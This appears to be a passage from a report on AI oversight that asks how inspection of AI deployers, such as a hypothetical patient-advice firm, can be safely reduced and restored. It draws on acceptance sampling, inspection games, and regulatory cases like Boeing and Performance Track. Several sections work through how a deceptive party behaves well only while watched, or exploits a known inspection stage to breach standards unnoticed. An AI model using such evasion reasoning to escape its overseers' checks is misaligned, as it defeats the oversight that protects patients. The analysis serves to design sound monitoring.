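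For the patient-advice firm, the obvious comparison is whether each version sends an answer or holds it for a clinician. If the versions disagree on 60 of 3,000 questions, reviewers can start with those 60. Finding no new breach would bound the added rate at 0.1%, but adding the old bound of 0.1% gives 0.2%, twice the limit. To bring the total back to 0.1% with 95% confidence, the old record and the comparison would each need about 7,400 answers. Even when both versions send an answer, the new wording may turn general information into individual advice. Two language models seldom word an answer identically, so a person or another model has to decide which differences matter.

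The firm must not tune its system on the results of such a test and then present those results as proof. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) explains that once test results have influenced the candidate model, certifying it requires a new independent sample or a method designed for repeated looks at the data.

All of this requires knowing which version gave each answer. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that records without enough detail about past failures can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. The paper's ideal log includes the software version beside every decision. Without that entry, an overseer could add up 3,000 clean answers from three different models and prove very little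 about any of them.

After a change, an overseer should be slower to discard past failures than past successes. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes earlier work by Littlewood and Wright, which found that after a failure and a repair, it is more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume the repair changed nothing than to restart the count from zero. Suppose reviewers find a breach at the firm's 500th checked answer. Restarting would require 3,000 more clean answers, while keeping the breach would require about 4,250 more. With the simple bound used here, restarting requires more clean answers if the breach comes after about 1,750 answers, so a cautious overseer could ask for whichever number is larger.

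### Approval that nobody can withdraw

A deployer might also behave well only while being watched. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves how much harm this can do when approval is irrevocable and no checks follow. The proof is about an attacker with lasting access to an AI system, but it applies equally to a deceptive deployer that controls its own product.

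The deployer in the proof behaves exactly like a compliant one until it learns that it has been approved, and then starts to breach the standard. In the worst case, the expected number of extra breaches is at least

H(v − p)(1 − γ)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the patient-advice firm |
|---|---|---|
| H | Answers given after approval, none of them checked | 10,000, or one day's output |
| v | Breach rate once the deployer stops complying | 2% |
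| p | Breach rate if it had gone on complying | 0.1% |
| γ | Highest acceptable chance of refusing a compliant deployer | 5% |

With these values, there would be about 180 extra breaches a day (10,000 × 0.019 × 0.95), or about 66,000 over a year without checks.

During the checks, the overseer sees the same behaviour from the deceptive deployer as from a compliant one, so it approves both equally often. Since it approves a compliant deployer at least 95% of the time, it does the same for the deceptive one. Each answer after approval then adds v − p, or 1.9 percentage points, to the chance of a breach.

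The formula does not include the number of answers checked before approval, so an overseer that read 300,000 answers instead of 3,000 would face the same 180 extra breaches if it still approved compliant firms at the same rate. It could reduce that number by refusing more compliant firms, or to zero by approving nobody. The 5% in the example already assumes a more forgiving test than requiring 3,000 answers without a breach, since a firm with a breach rate of exactly 0.1% would fail that test nineteen times in twenty.

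The result depends on the deployer knowing when the checks have ended. If the overseer keeps checking a few answers at random and the deployer cannot tell which, the deployer has no safe moment to switch. A provider that hosts the model can sample this way unannounced, but an auditor who visits by appointment cannot.

Singh also proves that continued observation slows the growth of extra breaches if the overseer can revoke approval permanently. Without observation, the extra breaches grow in proportion to the number of answers. With a suitable monitor, breaches in excess of a chosen reference rate grow roughly with the square root of the number of answers, so a deployment a hundred times as long allows only a little more than ten times as many. This holds even if the deployer knows the monitor's rule and can see its current reading.

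The guarantee applies to long deployments and does not ensure that breaches will be few in the first few days. It covers only breaches above the reference rate, so a deployer whose honest rate is well below that could get somewhat worse unnoticed. It also requires trustworthy observations of every outcome. An overseer that reads 1 answer in 100, and misses some of the breaches in those, is in a weaker position, somewhere between Singh's two cases.

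### Deployers that are not adversaries

Most deployers are presumably not planning to deceive anyone, and it would be strange to treat every hospital supplier as if it were. Singh's theorem describes the worst case but does not give its probability. An ordinary firm runs the same software whether or not an answer will be checked, and doing otherwise would take extra work.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes a statistical version of this reply. It argues that someone who has observed no events should use everything else they know, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Treating the 95% bound as a forecast can lead to poor decisions. Someone who did this after 3,000 clean answers would plan for 10 breaches a day. An observer who started out thinking every breach rate equally likely would expect about 3. If the records of comparable firms justified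 expecting 1 breach in 10,000 answers, and the observer gave that expectation as much weight as 10,000 checked answers, the forecast would fall below 1 a day.

Clinical staffing, a sound process for approving changes and a history of reporting its own mistakes are all reasons to expect fewer breaches from a firm, and an overseer that ignored them would waste reviewers' time. But that expectation needs evidence of its own. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) makes the related point that a failure-free record helps an assessor only if other evidence rules out the pessimistic explanations for it. Here those explanations include a reviewer who cannot recognise a breach and a sample that leaves out the difficult questions.

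Good intentions also do not guarantee that behaviour stays the same after checks are reduced. A clinician who knows that nobody samples the approvals may start to skim them, and the inspection schedule affects how tempting that is. A provider's update can also change the system a firm uses, however good the firm's intentions. For an honest deployer, a system that has changed is probably a greater worry than one that has been concealed.

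A clean record supports a claim about one version of the system, limited to the period and the kinds of question that the overseer sampled. If the system and its use stay the same, the record also supports a forecast for a limited period ahead. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this works for a new type of aircraft. Flight tests before certification might amount to about a thousand flights, which cannot establish safety over the hundreds of millions that the type may eventually make. But together with other evidence about the design, they can justify operating a small fleet for the first six months. Failure-free operation in those months then supports operating a larger fleet for the next six.

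The patient-advice firm could earn trust in the same way. If reviewers catch 60% of breaches, 100 checks a day would give the firm an adequate record for its current model in 50 days, and the overseer could then reasonably check less for a while. But if the overseer cut the sample to 10 a day and kept it there after an update, a full record for the new version would take 500 days. At that rate, the firm would never complete a record if its provider replaced the model every six months.

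## Rules for reducing and restoring inspection

An overseer that cuts the patient-advice firm's sample to 10 answers a day saves money at once, but the harm from the missing checks may take months to appear. This makes it easy to cut a sample and forget to restore it. Manufacturers had the same problem with their suppliers, and from the 1940s statisticians wrote rules that set in advance when to reduce inspection and when to restore it. These rules suit a supplier whose fault rate doesn't depend on how closely it is checked. Economists have studied the harder case, in which the supplier notices light checking and takes advantage of it.

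### Dodge's plan for a steady breach rate

In 1943 Harold Dodge, a founder of statistical quality control, published a plan for items that leave a production line one after another. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, reviews it along with its many variants. It has two steps:

1. Check every item until i in a row are clean.
2. Then check only a random fraction f of the items. At the first faulty one, return to step 1.

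Suppose the overseer of the patient-advice firm sets i at 1,000 and f at 2%. Its reviewers read every answer until they have seen 1,000 clean ones in a row. After that they read 1 in 50, or about 200 a day. If they find a single breach among those, they go back to reading every answer.

The workload depends on the firm's true breach rate, r. On average, a spell of full checking lasts for u answers and a spell of sampling for v answers, where

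u = (1 − (1 − r)^i) / (r(1 − r)^i)

v = 1/(f × r)

The formula for v follows from the fact that reviewers have to read 1/r answers on average before they meet a breach, and they read only a fraction f of what the firm sends. Since they read all of u and a fraction f of v, the share of answers they read overall is

F = (u + fv)/(u + v) = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − r)^i)

If reviewers correct every breach they read, only breaches in unread answers reach patients. The average breach rate after review is then r(1 − F), where r is the breach rate before review and F is the average fraction of answers read.

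For a firm whose breach rate is exactly at its 0.1% limit, full checking lasts about 1,720 answers and sampling lasts about 50,000, of which reviewers read 1,000. Reviewers read 2,720 answers out of 51,720 in total, or 5.3%. The table gives results for other breach rates, assuming 10,000 answers a day.

| True breach rate | Share of answers read | Breaches the system produces a day | Breaches that reach patients a day |
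|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2.2% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.05% | 3.3% | 5 | 4.8 |
| 0.1% | 5.3% | 10 | 9.5 |
| 0.2% | 13% | 20 | 17 |
| 0.31% | 31% | 31 | 21 |
| 0.5% | 75% | 50 | 12 |
| 1% | 99.8% | 100 | 0.2 |

The plan gives a good firm's patients little protection, because reviewers read few of its answers. A very bad firm almost never leaves full checking, so few of its breaches reach patients. The worst case is a firm with a breach rate of about 0.31%. Such a firm reaches the sampling stage fairly often and still commits enough breaches to do harm there. Its patients receive breaches at an average rate of 0.21%, twice the agreed limit.

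An overseer that wants the worst average to be 0.1% can keep f at 2% and raise i to about 2,130. It would then read 15% of the answers from a firm at the limit and about 6% from a firm at half the limit.

These figures assume that the breach rate stays constant and that a breach in one answer doesn't make a breach in the next more or less likely. Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, call a process with both properties "in statistical control". A firm whose hold-for-review software fails one day in ten is not in statistical control, even if its long-run average breach rate never changes.

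The figures also assume that reviewers recognise every breach they read. If they recognise only 60%, a firm with a 1% breach rate sends its patients about 46 breaches a day instead of 0.2. The plan then no longer caps the number of breaches that reach patients, because reviewers miss four in ten even under full checking, and the number missed keeps growing with the firm's breach rate.

Reviewers must also correct each breach before the patient reads the answer. If they review answers after delivery, every breach in the table's third column reaches a patient, and the plan only helps the overseer decide when to worry.

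Staffing is a practical obstacle. At three minutes an answer, the sampling stage takes 10 hours of reading a day. A firm at its limit would also trigger full checking about every five days, and each round would cover about four hours of traffic. Keeping up would take about 21 clinicians reading at once, and few overseers could find them on short notice. Hryniewicz considers the switch to full checking after a single fault the weakest point of the plan.

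In 1951 Dodge and Torrey proposed a gentler version, which returns to full checking only if a second fault turns up among the next k sampled items. If k is also 1,000, a firm at its limit would face full checking about every 13 days, but the worst average would rise to 0.26%.

Belyaev's 1975 plan is stricter. Each breach that reviewers find during full checking adds 1,000 to the number of clean answers the firm still needs. A firm with one breach per 1,000 answers adds to that number as fast as it reduces it, and in the long run it stays under full checking permanently. A firm at half the limit leaves full checking after about 2,000 answers on average. With i and f unchanged, the worst average is 0.075%, which is below the agreed limit. This looks like the better design for an overseer that wants to separate firms that meet the standard from those that don't, although in practice permanent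 full checking would probably mean ending the arrangement.

### Switching rules in industrial standards

Dodge's plan has two levels of inspection, and inspectors using it judge a supplier item by item. Most industrial buyers judge whole batches, called lots, from a sample of each. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), a forerunner of the international standard ISO 2859-1, has three levels. Inspection starts at the normal level and changes level as follows.

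| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Inspectors reject 2 lots out of any 5 or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Inspectors accept 5 lots in a row |
| Normal to reduced | Inspectors have accepted the last 10 lots, their samples contained few enough faults, production is steady, and reduced inspection is considered desirable |
| Reduced to normal | Inspectors reject 1 lot or pass one only marginally, production becomes irregular, or other conditions call for it |
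| Sampling stops | Inspectors reject 5 lots in total during a spell of tightened inspection; it resumes, at the tightened level, only after corrective action |

For the patient-advice firm, the overseer could treat each day's answers as a lot, read 100 of them and reject any day with a breach in the sample. Over any five days, a firm at its limit would have about a 7% chance of moving to tightened inspection, and a firm at three times its limit about a 39% chance. The firm at its limit would get through ten days without a rejection 37% of the time, and the worse firm 5% of the time. Ten accepted days amount to 1,000 clean answers, which by the zero-failure bound support only a claim that the breach rate is below about 0.3%. To support a claim that the firm is within its contractual limit, the overseer would have to require thirty accepted days.

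The standard applies the rules separately to each class of fault. A firm could therefore move to reduced inspection for missing AI disclosures while staying at normal inspection for unreviewed dose advice. The Department of Defense warns that its sampling plans don't suit quality levels measured in faults per million, so they would not help with a breach as rare and serious as a lethal dose.

ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the current edition of ISO 2859-1, keeps this structure and adds a further stage in which inspectors skip some lots entirely. Suppliers must qualify for that stage, and inspectors choose at random which lots to skip. An earlier edition replaced the count of ten lots with a running score. In a chart in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, which predates the 2026 edition, the threshold for reduced inspection is 30 points, and reduced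 inspection ends after one rejected lot. ISO presents the standard as suitable for services, records and administrative procedures as well as goods, so an overseer could in principle use it on a chatbot.

Under ISO's rules, the switch to tightened inspection is automatic, but the authority in charge decides whether to allow reduced inspection, even when a supplier with a good record asks for it. The same asymmetry seems sensible for AI deployers, because an overseer that has to argue for every increase in checking will probably increase it too late.

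The standard covers a continuing series of lots from one producer using one production process, and a buyer must apply it separately to each process. For the patient-advice firm, a retrained model is arguably a new process and needs its own count. If the firm sends children's questions to one model and adults' to another, it has two processes. Similarly, a US food-inspection rule reproduced by LegalFix requires the ten lots to come from one applicant at one location and from the previous six months.

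eMilSpec's *MIL-STD-1916*, a copy of another US military standard, adds a condition that the older rules lack. Before inspection returns from tightened to normal, the supplier must have corrected the cause of the faults as well as passed five lots in a row. For a fine-tuner this would mean explaining why the model gave unreviewed dose advice, which is harder than replacing a worn tool. Without that condition, however, a firm can return to normal inspection because of a lucky week.

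A 1985 ISO standard, reprinted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Sampling Inspection Procedures* (1995), says there is "little doubt" that many industries do not apply the switching rules. It lists their "reasons or excuses", including intermittent production, small or isolated lots, and the claim that an industry's product is special, and accepts that some may be valid. AI deployers could plausibly offer most of these. A buyer who uses the sampling tables without the switching rules removes the supplier's incentive to improve and gives up the automatic tightening of inspection.

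### Deployers that respond to the rule

ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999), the edition before the current one, gives its purpose as inducing good quality through "economic and psychological pressure". A supplier that improves under this pressure may do worse when it eases. Suppose the patient-advice firm could tell which step of Dodge's plan was in force. It could give 1,000 clean answers under full checking and then breach the standard with every answer until reviewers caught one. With 2% sampling, 49 breaches would get through on average before reviewers caught the fiftieth. That is 49 of every 1,050 answers, or 4.7%, more than twenty times the worst average for a firm with a steady breach rate.

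Lieberman (1953) proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* that the plan still guarantees a limit when the process isn't in statistical control, though not the same limit as Dodge's. The general formula for this limit is (1/f − 1)/(1/f + i). Critics have called the conditions behind it unrealistic. Hryniewicz cites a 1965 paper by White that compares the supplier in this scenario to an all-knowing "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector.

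Hillier's 1964 model is closer to what might happen to an honest firm. The process runs at an acceptable rate and then jumps to a bad one, as it might when a provider replaces the underlying AI model. Hillier counts the extra faults that get through beyond the plan's steady-rate limit. Here they come to at most about 48 on average if every answer becomes a breach, and about 22 if the new rate is 1%. In both cases reviewers miss about 49 breaches on average before they catch one. But at 1% those breaches are spread over about half a day, so the steady-rate limit already allows for more of them.

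A deployer doesn't have to be a demon to notice that nobody is checking. Suppose the firm could save $10,000 a month by letting its clinicians approve recommendations without reading them. It will comply, if money is all it cares about, when

q × L > g

where g is the gain from violating for a month, q is the chance that the overseer inspects that month and discovers the violation, and L is what the firm then loses. In thousands of dollars, with a gain of 10 and a penalty of 200, the break-even point is 5%, and any higher chance of inspection deters the firm. If discovery also costs the firm a trusted status worth 800, the total loss is 1,000 and the break-even point falls to 1%. On this arithmetic, a valuable trusted status partly pays for itself, because the overseer can check less while deterring just as well.

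The q in this formula differs from the share of answers that reviewers read. If a violation occurs in 100 answers a month and reviewers sample 2% of all answers, they have an 87% chance of reading at least one of the 100. But a single breach is weak evidence against a firm whose contract allows up to 10 a day. The penalty has to be for something an honest firm would rarely do, such as logging a clinical review that never took place.

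Mistaken findings weaken deterrence too, because a firm that may lose its status anyway has less reason to comply. If an inspection exposes 60% of violating firms and wrongly condemns 10% of compliant ones, a violation raises an inspected firm's chance of losing its status by only 50 percentage points. The overseer must then inspect with a probability above 2% instead of 1%, and some compliant firms will lose a status worth $800,000.

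The overseer also has incentives. Suppose an audit costs it 4 and catching a violator is worth 40 to it, again in thousands of dollars. If it expects the firm to comply, it saves the money by not auditing, but if the firm expects no audit, it violates. Game theorists call this an inspection game, and it has no stable outcome in which both sides behave predictably. In equilibrium, each side acts just often enough to leave the other indifferent between its two options. The overseer audits 5% of the time, given the penalty of 200, and the firm violates 4/40 of the time, or one month in ten.

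In this equilibrium, raising the firm's loss to 1,000 reduces audits from 5% to 1% of months, but the firm still commits violations in one month in ten. So the trusted status saves the overseer money without protecting more patients. For the firm to always comply, the overseer has to commit to auditing slightly more often than the break-even rate, even when audits never find anything. It could do this by writing a minimum rate into the contract or by paying an outside auditor in advance.

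### Lenient and strict groups

Overseers often can't impose a loss large enough to deter violations. In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), Harrington tried to explain why most US firms seemed to comply with pollution rules even though regulators rarely inspected or fined them. He proposed that regulators sort firms by their records. In his model, firms in a lenient group face few inspections and small fines or none. If an inspector finds a violation, the firm moves to a strict group with more inspections and larger fines. A firm that passes an inspection there has some chance of returning to the lenient group.

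Suppose the gain from violating is still 10 a month, but the largest possible fine is 15. Inspectors visit each firm in the lenient group with a 5% chance each month and move violators to the strict group without fining them. In the strict group, they visit with a 50% chance and impose the full fine on violators. The expected fine there is 7.5 a month, which is less than the gain, so a firm looking only one month ahead would still violate. But a firm that passes an inspection can return to the lenient group and resume violating with little risk, so a firm that looks further ahead complies in the strict group. Harrington called this extra incentive enforcement leverage.

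If one clean inspection is enough for release, the firm spends on average 20 months in the lenient group for every 2 in the strict group, and it violates in all 20. It complies only in the strict group, when inspectors are likely to come, so an overseer that judged it by its record there would conclude that it was safe to trust.

Slower release increases compliance up to a point. If the average stay in the strict group rises to 20 months, the firm complies half the time. At 60 months it complies three-quarters of the time, but its costs then equal those of violating in both groups and paying the fines, so with any longer stay it would stop complying altogether. These figures ignore interest, which would make a distant release worth even less. Deterring every violation with a fine of 15 would require a monthly inspection chance above 67%, so using two groups saves a great deal of inspection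 by accepting violations in the lenient group.

In this model, frequent inspections cost a compliant firm nothing, so a firm that complied in both groups would be equally well off in either. It would have no reason to fear demotion to the strict group, and so no reason to comply in the lenient group, where inspections are rare.

This limits the earlier example of a status worth $800,000. The status deters violations only through benefits that an honest firm would miss, such as shorter delays, fewer strangers reading patients' conversations and customers who prefer a trusted supplier. The freedom to violate standards unnoticed adds no deterrent, even though a dishonest firm might value it most. The burdens that deployers complain about may therefore be part of why they fear demotion. If providers develop inspections that barely burden deployers, they will have to find some other penalty.

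### Surprise inspections and long records

An overseer with a fixed number of inspections also has to choose when to use them. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm whose quality persists for a while and then changes in a way that depends on the firm's effort at the time. The firm benefits from a good reputation, which an inspection can confirm or destroy. The overseer wants to keep the firm making an effort and to know its current quality.

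Scheduled reviews give the firm less incentive to make an effort just after a review than just before one. Suppose the effects of the patient-advice firm's effort today, such as training a clinician properly, last 10 days on average before staff turnover or a software change undoes them. If a review has just ended and the next is 30 days away, the chance that today's effort will still matter at the next review is only about 5%. That chance rises towards 100% as the review approaches. If the overseer instead inspects at random, once every 30 days on average, the chance that today's effort will still matter at the next inspection is 25%, whatever the day. Scheduled reviews would have to take place every 14 days to give the firm as strong an incentive on the first day after a review as random inspection does.

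The need for information, by contrast, favours inspecting at regular intervals. An overseer that inspected yesterday learns little by inspecting again today, because little can have changed, but after two months it knows much less about the firm's current state. Varas and colleagues find that the overseer should inspect at random when the main difficulty is keeping the firm working, in some cases after a period with no inspections following each one. They find that scheduled reviews are better when information matters most and the firm needs little encouragement.

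This suggests using both random sampling and scheduled reviews to oversee AI deployers. Randomly sampling answers would maintain the deployer's incentive to meet the agreed standards, and a review after each model update would show the overseer how the updated system behaves. The quiet period without inspections is a risk in practice, because real inspections can miss problems, while in the theoretical model they reveal quality perfectly.

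Reputation weakens as an incentive once it is well established. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) analyse a long-lived player who might be committed to good behaviour or only imitating it. Others observe its conduct imperfectly, so a bad result might be bad luck. Cripps and colleagues prove that an imitator who would gain by deviating cannot keep up a false reputation for ever.

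Suppose a bad audit result is three times as likely from an opportunistic firm as from a committed one. If the overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that the firm is committed, one bad result lowers that estimate to 25%. If the estimate starts at 99%, the same result lowers it only to 97%. A firm with an excellent reputation therefore loses little of it from an occasional lapse, which gives the firm a reason to lapse more often. Over a long enough time, the lapses accumulate and the overseer learns whether the firm is committed or opportunistic.

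The theorem describes the very long run and doesn't give the number of patients who receive bad advice before the overseer learns. Nor does it show that reputation is useless, since an imitator may behave well for years to build one. It also applies to observers who act only on their current beliefs. An overseer that commits to a rule can respond more harshly than its beliefs would justify. Under Dodge's plan, for example, one breach restores full checking, however many clean answers came before it.

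Limiting how far back the record goes, as the US food rule does with its six-month window, has a similar effect. The drawback is that the overseer discards evidence that would help it estimate an honest firm's breach rate. Cripps and colleagues point out that reputations can also last if observers' uncertainty keeps being renewed. New owners, new clinicians and a new model all give the overseer a reason to be less sure of the patient-advice firm, and a rule could require the overseer to lower its confidence after any of these changes.

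### Rewarding cooperation

The discussion so far has assumed that the firm cares only about money. Ayres and Braithwaite argue in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that this assumption describes most companies poorly, and that regulators who act on it make things worse. Some managers comply because they think it is right or because they care about their reputation. Treating such managers as suspects breeds resentment and can lead a firm to hide problems it would otherwise have fixed. A regulator that starts with punishment also spends its limited budget on litigation.

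Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* recommends that regulators start with cooperation and escalate only if a firm exploits it. Its enforcement pyramid has persuasion at the base, where most cases should end, followed by warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the licence and finally its revocation. The regulator moves up when a firm refuses to cooperate and back down when it reforms. The sanctions at the top make persuasion work, because a firm that knows the regulator can close it has good reason to listen.

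Much of this applies well to AI deployers. An overseer relies on the patient-advice firm to report incidents and to disclose what its software does after the model has answered. If the firm loses its status whenever it reports a mistake, it will report fewer mistakes. A mild response probably improves safety more than a harsh one when a deployer finds a breach itself, reports it promptly and fixes the cause.

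Harrington's result, by contrast, counts against easy forgiveness. A firm that can win back lenient treatment with one good inspection may simply alternate between violating and reforming, and a regulator that always comes back down the enforcement pyramid makes this easy. The two views differ mainly on how many deployers calculate this way, which nobody has measured for AI companies.

They are easier to reconcile if the overseer separates how it responds to a breach from how hard it looks for one. Ayres and Braithwaite's strategy requires a regulator to notice when a firm stops cooperating. An overseer that rewards cooperation by reading almost nothing can't tell when to escalate. It could instead keep reading a modest random sample from every deployer and reward the cooperative ones with warnings instead of penalties, time to fix problems, and fewer burdensome audits. A provider that inspects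 its own large customers may also become too friendly with them. To counter such capture, Ayres and Braithwaite propose giving public-interest groups access to the regulator's information and a place in the negotiations. For medical advice, a patients' organisation could take that role.

### Permission that expires

Some proposals for AI would make permission to operate temporary. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes that an authority issue a digitally signed certificate for each deployment, with an expiry date and a status that anyone relying on it can look up. The certificate would cover a particular combination of model, data, permitted actions, human supervision, technical controls and intended use. A hospital could see, for example, that the patient-advice firm had permission to give general information but not to recommend doses.

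The authority would score each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, externality (harm to third parties), control and auditability. In high-risk settings, every score must reach a threshold that depends on the jurisdiction and the field, so that good performance in one area can't make up for poor performance in another. Where safety is at stake, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also reach the threshold. A newly updated model with few checked answers would often fail this condition because its scores would be too uncertain. The formula needs some correction, since it only makes sense if a high risk score means low risk.

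The authority could approve a deployment, approve it with conditions, or refuse it. Conditions might include more logging, a human veto or faster reassessment. The authority could also suspend or revoke a certificate after a serious incident, a change in the law or drift in the model. These intermediate steps matter because an overseer whose only sanction is to shut down a large customer will hesitate to use it. For the same reason, a provider's existing right to withdraw access may deter its biggest deployers less than its smallest.

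Revocation depends on somebody noticing a problem. Singh's guarantee for revocable approval, for instance, requires an overseer that keeps watching. An expiry date works even if nobody is watching, because the permission lapses unless someone renews it. The expiry can also apply only to the reduced inspection, so that the product keeps running. The patient-advice firm's lower sampling rate could end after six months or at the next model update, whichever came first, and the overseer would then return to 100 random checks a day. To renew the lower rate, the firm would have to show a clean record for the version it was running.

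## What happened when other regulators reduced inspection

Four well-documented attempts to reduce inspection, covering aircraft, factories, nuclear material and medical software, give some idea of how regulators behave once they trust a company, which written rules don't show. The cases show what each regulator stopped checking and who noticed when something went wrong. They can't establish how often reduced inspection fails, because cases like these attract investigators when people die, a programme closes or a regulator tries something new, while quieter arrangements leave fewer records.

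### Boeing and delegated certification

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of each new airliner and then certifies every aircraft built to that design. It delegates much of this work to manufacturers that have the technical staff, the experience with its rules and an approved set of procedures. Boeing employs the people in its certification unit, but the FAA (2026) describes the unit as an independent group within the company that represents the agency.

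The 737 MAX had flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing made the software considerably more powerful during development. The company did not submit certification documents on that change to the FAA, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

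The Department of Transportation's inspector general, who audits the FAA from outside the agency, investigated. The resulting report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that gaps in the process led to a significant misunderstanding of the MCAS software. According to World of Aviation, the investigation also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash, and that the FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had just 47 employees.

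The patient-advice firm could create the same problem without breaking any procedure. Its overseer might review a model that gives only general information, and the firm might then make the model more willing to comment on a patient's own readings. If the paperwork still describes the earlier behaviour, even an overseer who reads it carefully will be reassured about a version that is no longer in use.

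Boeing's unit also had a problem with undue pressure. The FAA took steps to address it, but the DOT Office of Inspector General doubted that the agency's oversight could identify future high-risk concerns there. To decide whether the aircraft could fly again, the FAA repeated simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The Senate Commerce Committee, whose staff began hearing from whistleblowers weeks after the second crash, concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced those tests.

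In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue 737 MAX airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished aircraft is safe to operate. In 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production problems. The FAA could not have prevented the MCAS crashes by issuing the certificates itself, because the fault was in the approved design. An FAA inspector comparing a new aircraft with that design would have found that they matched.

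The next serious failure came in January 2024, when a side panel came off a 737 MAX 9 in flight, even though the FAA had been issuing the certificates for that model itself for more than four years. Inspectors then monitored assembly on site and the agency capped monthly production, according to American Machinist's *FAA Allowing Boeing to Certify 737s, 787s*. An inspection at the end of the line can easily miss a fault that later assembly work has covered.

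On 29 September 2025, the FAA gave Boeing back part of its authority to issue certificates. Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA (2025) said this would free inspectors to watch the production process. After eight months in which quality findings were comparable in Boeing's weeks and the FAA's, the FAA returned the task to Boeing for all aircraft of both types from 20 July 2026. The FAA says it will continue its audits and its inspections of critical assembly work.

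Alternating weeks is a better test than waiting for a clean record, because the company's results can be compared with the regulator's own. But the comparison needs many findings. Suppose the patient-advice firm's reviewers and the overseer's reviewers alternated weeks for eight months, each reading 100 random answers a day during their weeks. Each side would read about 12,000 answers. At a breach rate of 0.1%, reviewers who caught every breach would find about 12, and reviewers who missed half would find about 6. But if two equally good teams found 18 breaches between them, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. Aircraft inspections may produce many more findings, but the FAA's announcement gives no counts. Boeing also knew which weeks were its own, and the comparison covers only a period when the FAA was still checking every other week.

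### Performance Track

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched Performance Track in 2000 to reward factories and other sites that it considered environmental leaders. Applicants needed a sustained record of legal compliance, a formal system for managing their environmental effects, and outreach to the public. They also had to promise improvements beyond what the law required. The EPA accepted about three-quarters of applicants. It publicly recognized members and gave them low priority for routine inspections so that inspectors could spend more time on riskier sites.

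The EPA still visited about 10% of Performance Track members a year and collected annual progress reports, but it did not validate the reports. The main evidence on how well this worked is the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007). Early visits often found inadequate management systems, and the EPA began to require an independent assessment of these systems before a site could join. The EPA asked 20 sites to leave for not submitting reports and 25 because their management systems were inadequate. As of August 2006, it had not asked any to leave for breaking environmental law.

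This was despite violations at many sites. The auditors looked up 500 participating sites in the EPA's compliance database and found that about a quarter had received a notice of violation in the previous five years. The agency had collected about $6 million in penalties from 40 of them. Twenty sites had a current significant violation, and all twenty were among the 67 with the longest histories of smaller compliance problems. The programme's screening did not count those smaller problems. The database is a snapshot, so it can't prove that small problems precede large ones, but counting the small ones would have been an easy way to decide which sites to check. The patient-advice firm's overseer could count missing AI disclosures for the same purpose.

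The auditors then compared a random sample of 40 members with other facilities in their industries. Five, including two chemical plants, had not been inspected in the past five years, so the EPA had no information about whether they complied. Of the other 35, 22 had no compliance problems, and 13 did worse than their industry's average on at least one measure. Because the sample was small, the true share that did worse could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 54%. On toxic releases, 22 of the 27 members with data did better than their industry and 5 did worse.

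In its reply, the EPA said the audit had confirmed that members led their peers in environmental performance. But beating an industry average is weak evidence of leadership. If eight plants out of ten have no violations and the other two have five each, the average is one violation per plant, and 80% of plants beat it. In *Performance Track's Postmortem*, Coglianese and Nash (2014) found no evidence for the agency's sweeping claims about the programme. Members differed from non-members most in their propensity to engage with government and community groups. The selection process had some value, since an earlier study by the same researchers found that accepted applicants had better environmental records than rejected ones. But an overseer that relies on applications and meetings may similarly reward the AI deployers that communicate best.

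Performance Track provides better evidence about choosing whom to trust than about whether lighter inspection does damage. Federal inspections of members fell, but states carry out most environmental inspections in the United States, and state inspections of members largely continued. Only 11 of 57 states and territories gave members a low priority for inspection.

In December 2008, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Performance Track had praised companies with suspect records and had not independently confirmed their pledges, according to the newspaper's later article *EPA will cancel Performance Track* (2009). The programme had also recruited gift shops and post offices to raise its numbers, according to *Obama expected to kill key Bush EPA program* (2009). Coglianese and Nash count 37 Postal Service sites among the 547 members when the programme ended.

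A new administrator halted the programme in March 2009, two years after the audit. In a memo to EPA staff, she mentioned debate about its benefits and requests from Congress and others to reconsider it. A senior official told the Inquirer that the newspaper's findings had played a role. A notice in the Federal Register (2009) confirmed that the low inspection priority had ended for every member, so good performers lost it along with bad ones.

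### Integrated safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries which have promised not to build nuclear weapons keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. For decades its inspectors concentrated on the material each country declared. They checked the accounts, measured samples, and used seals and cameras to watch stores between visits. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA had been visiting regularly to check declared material.

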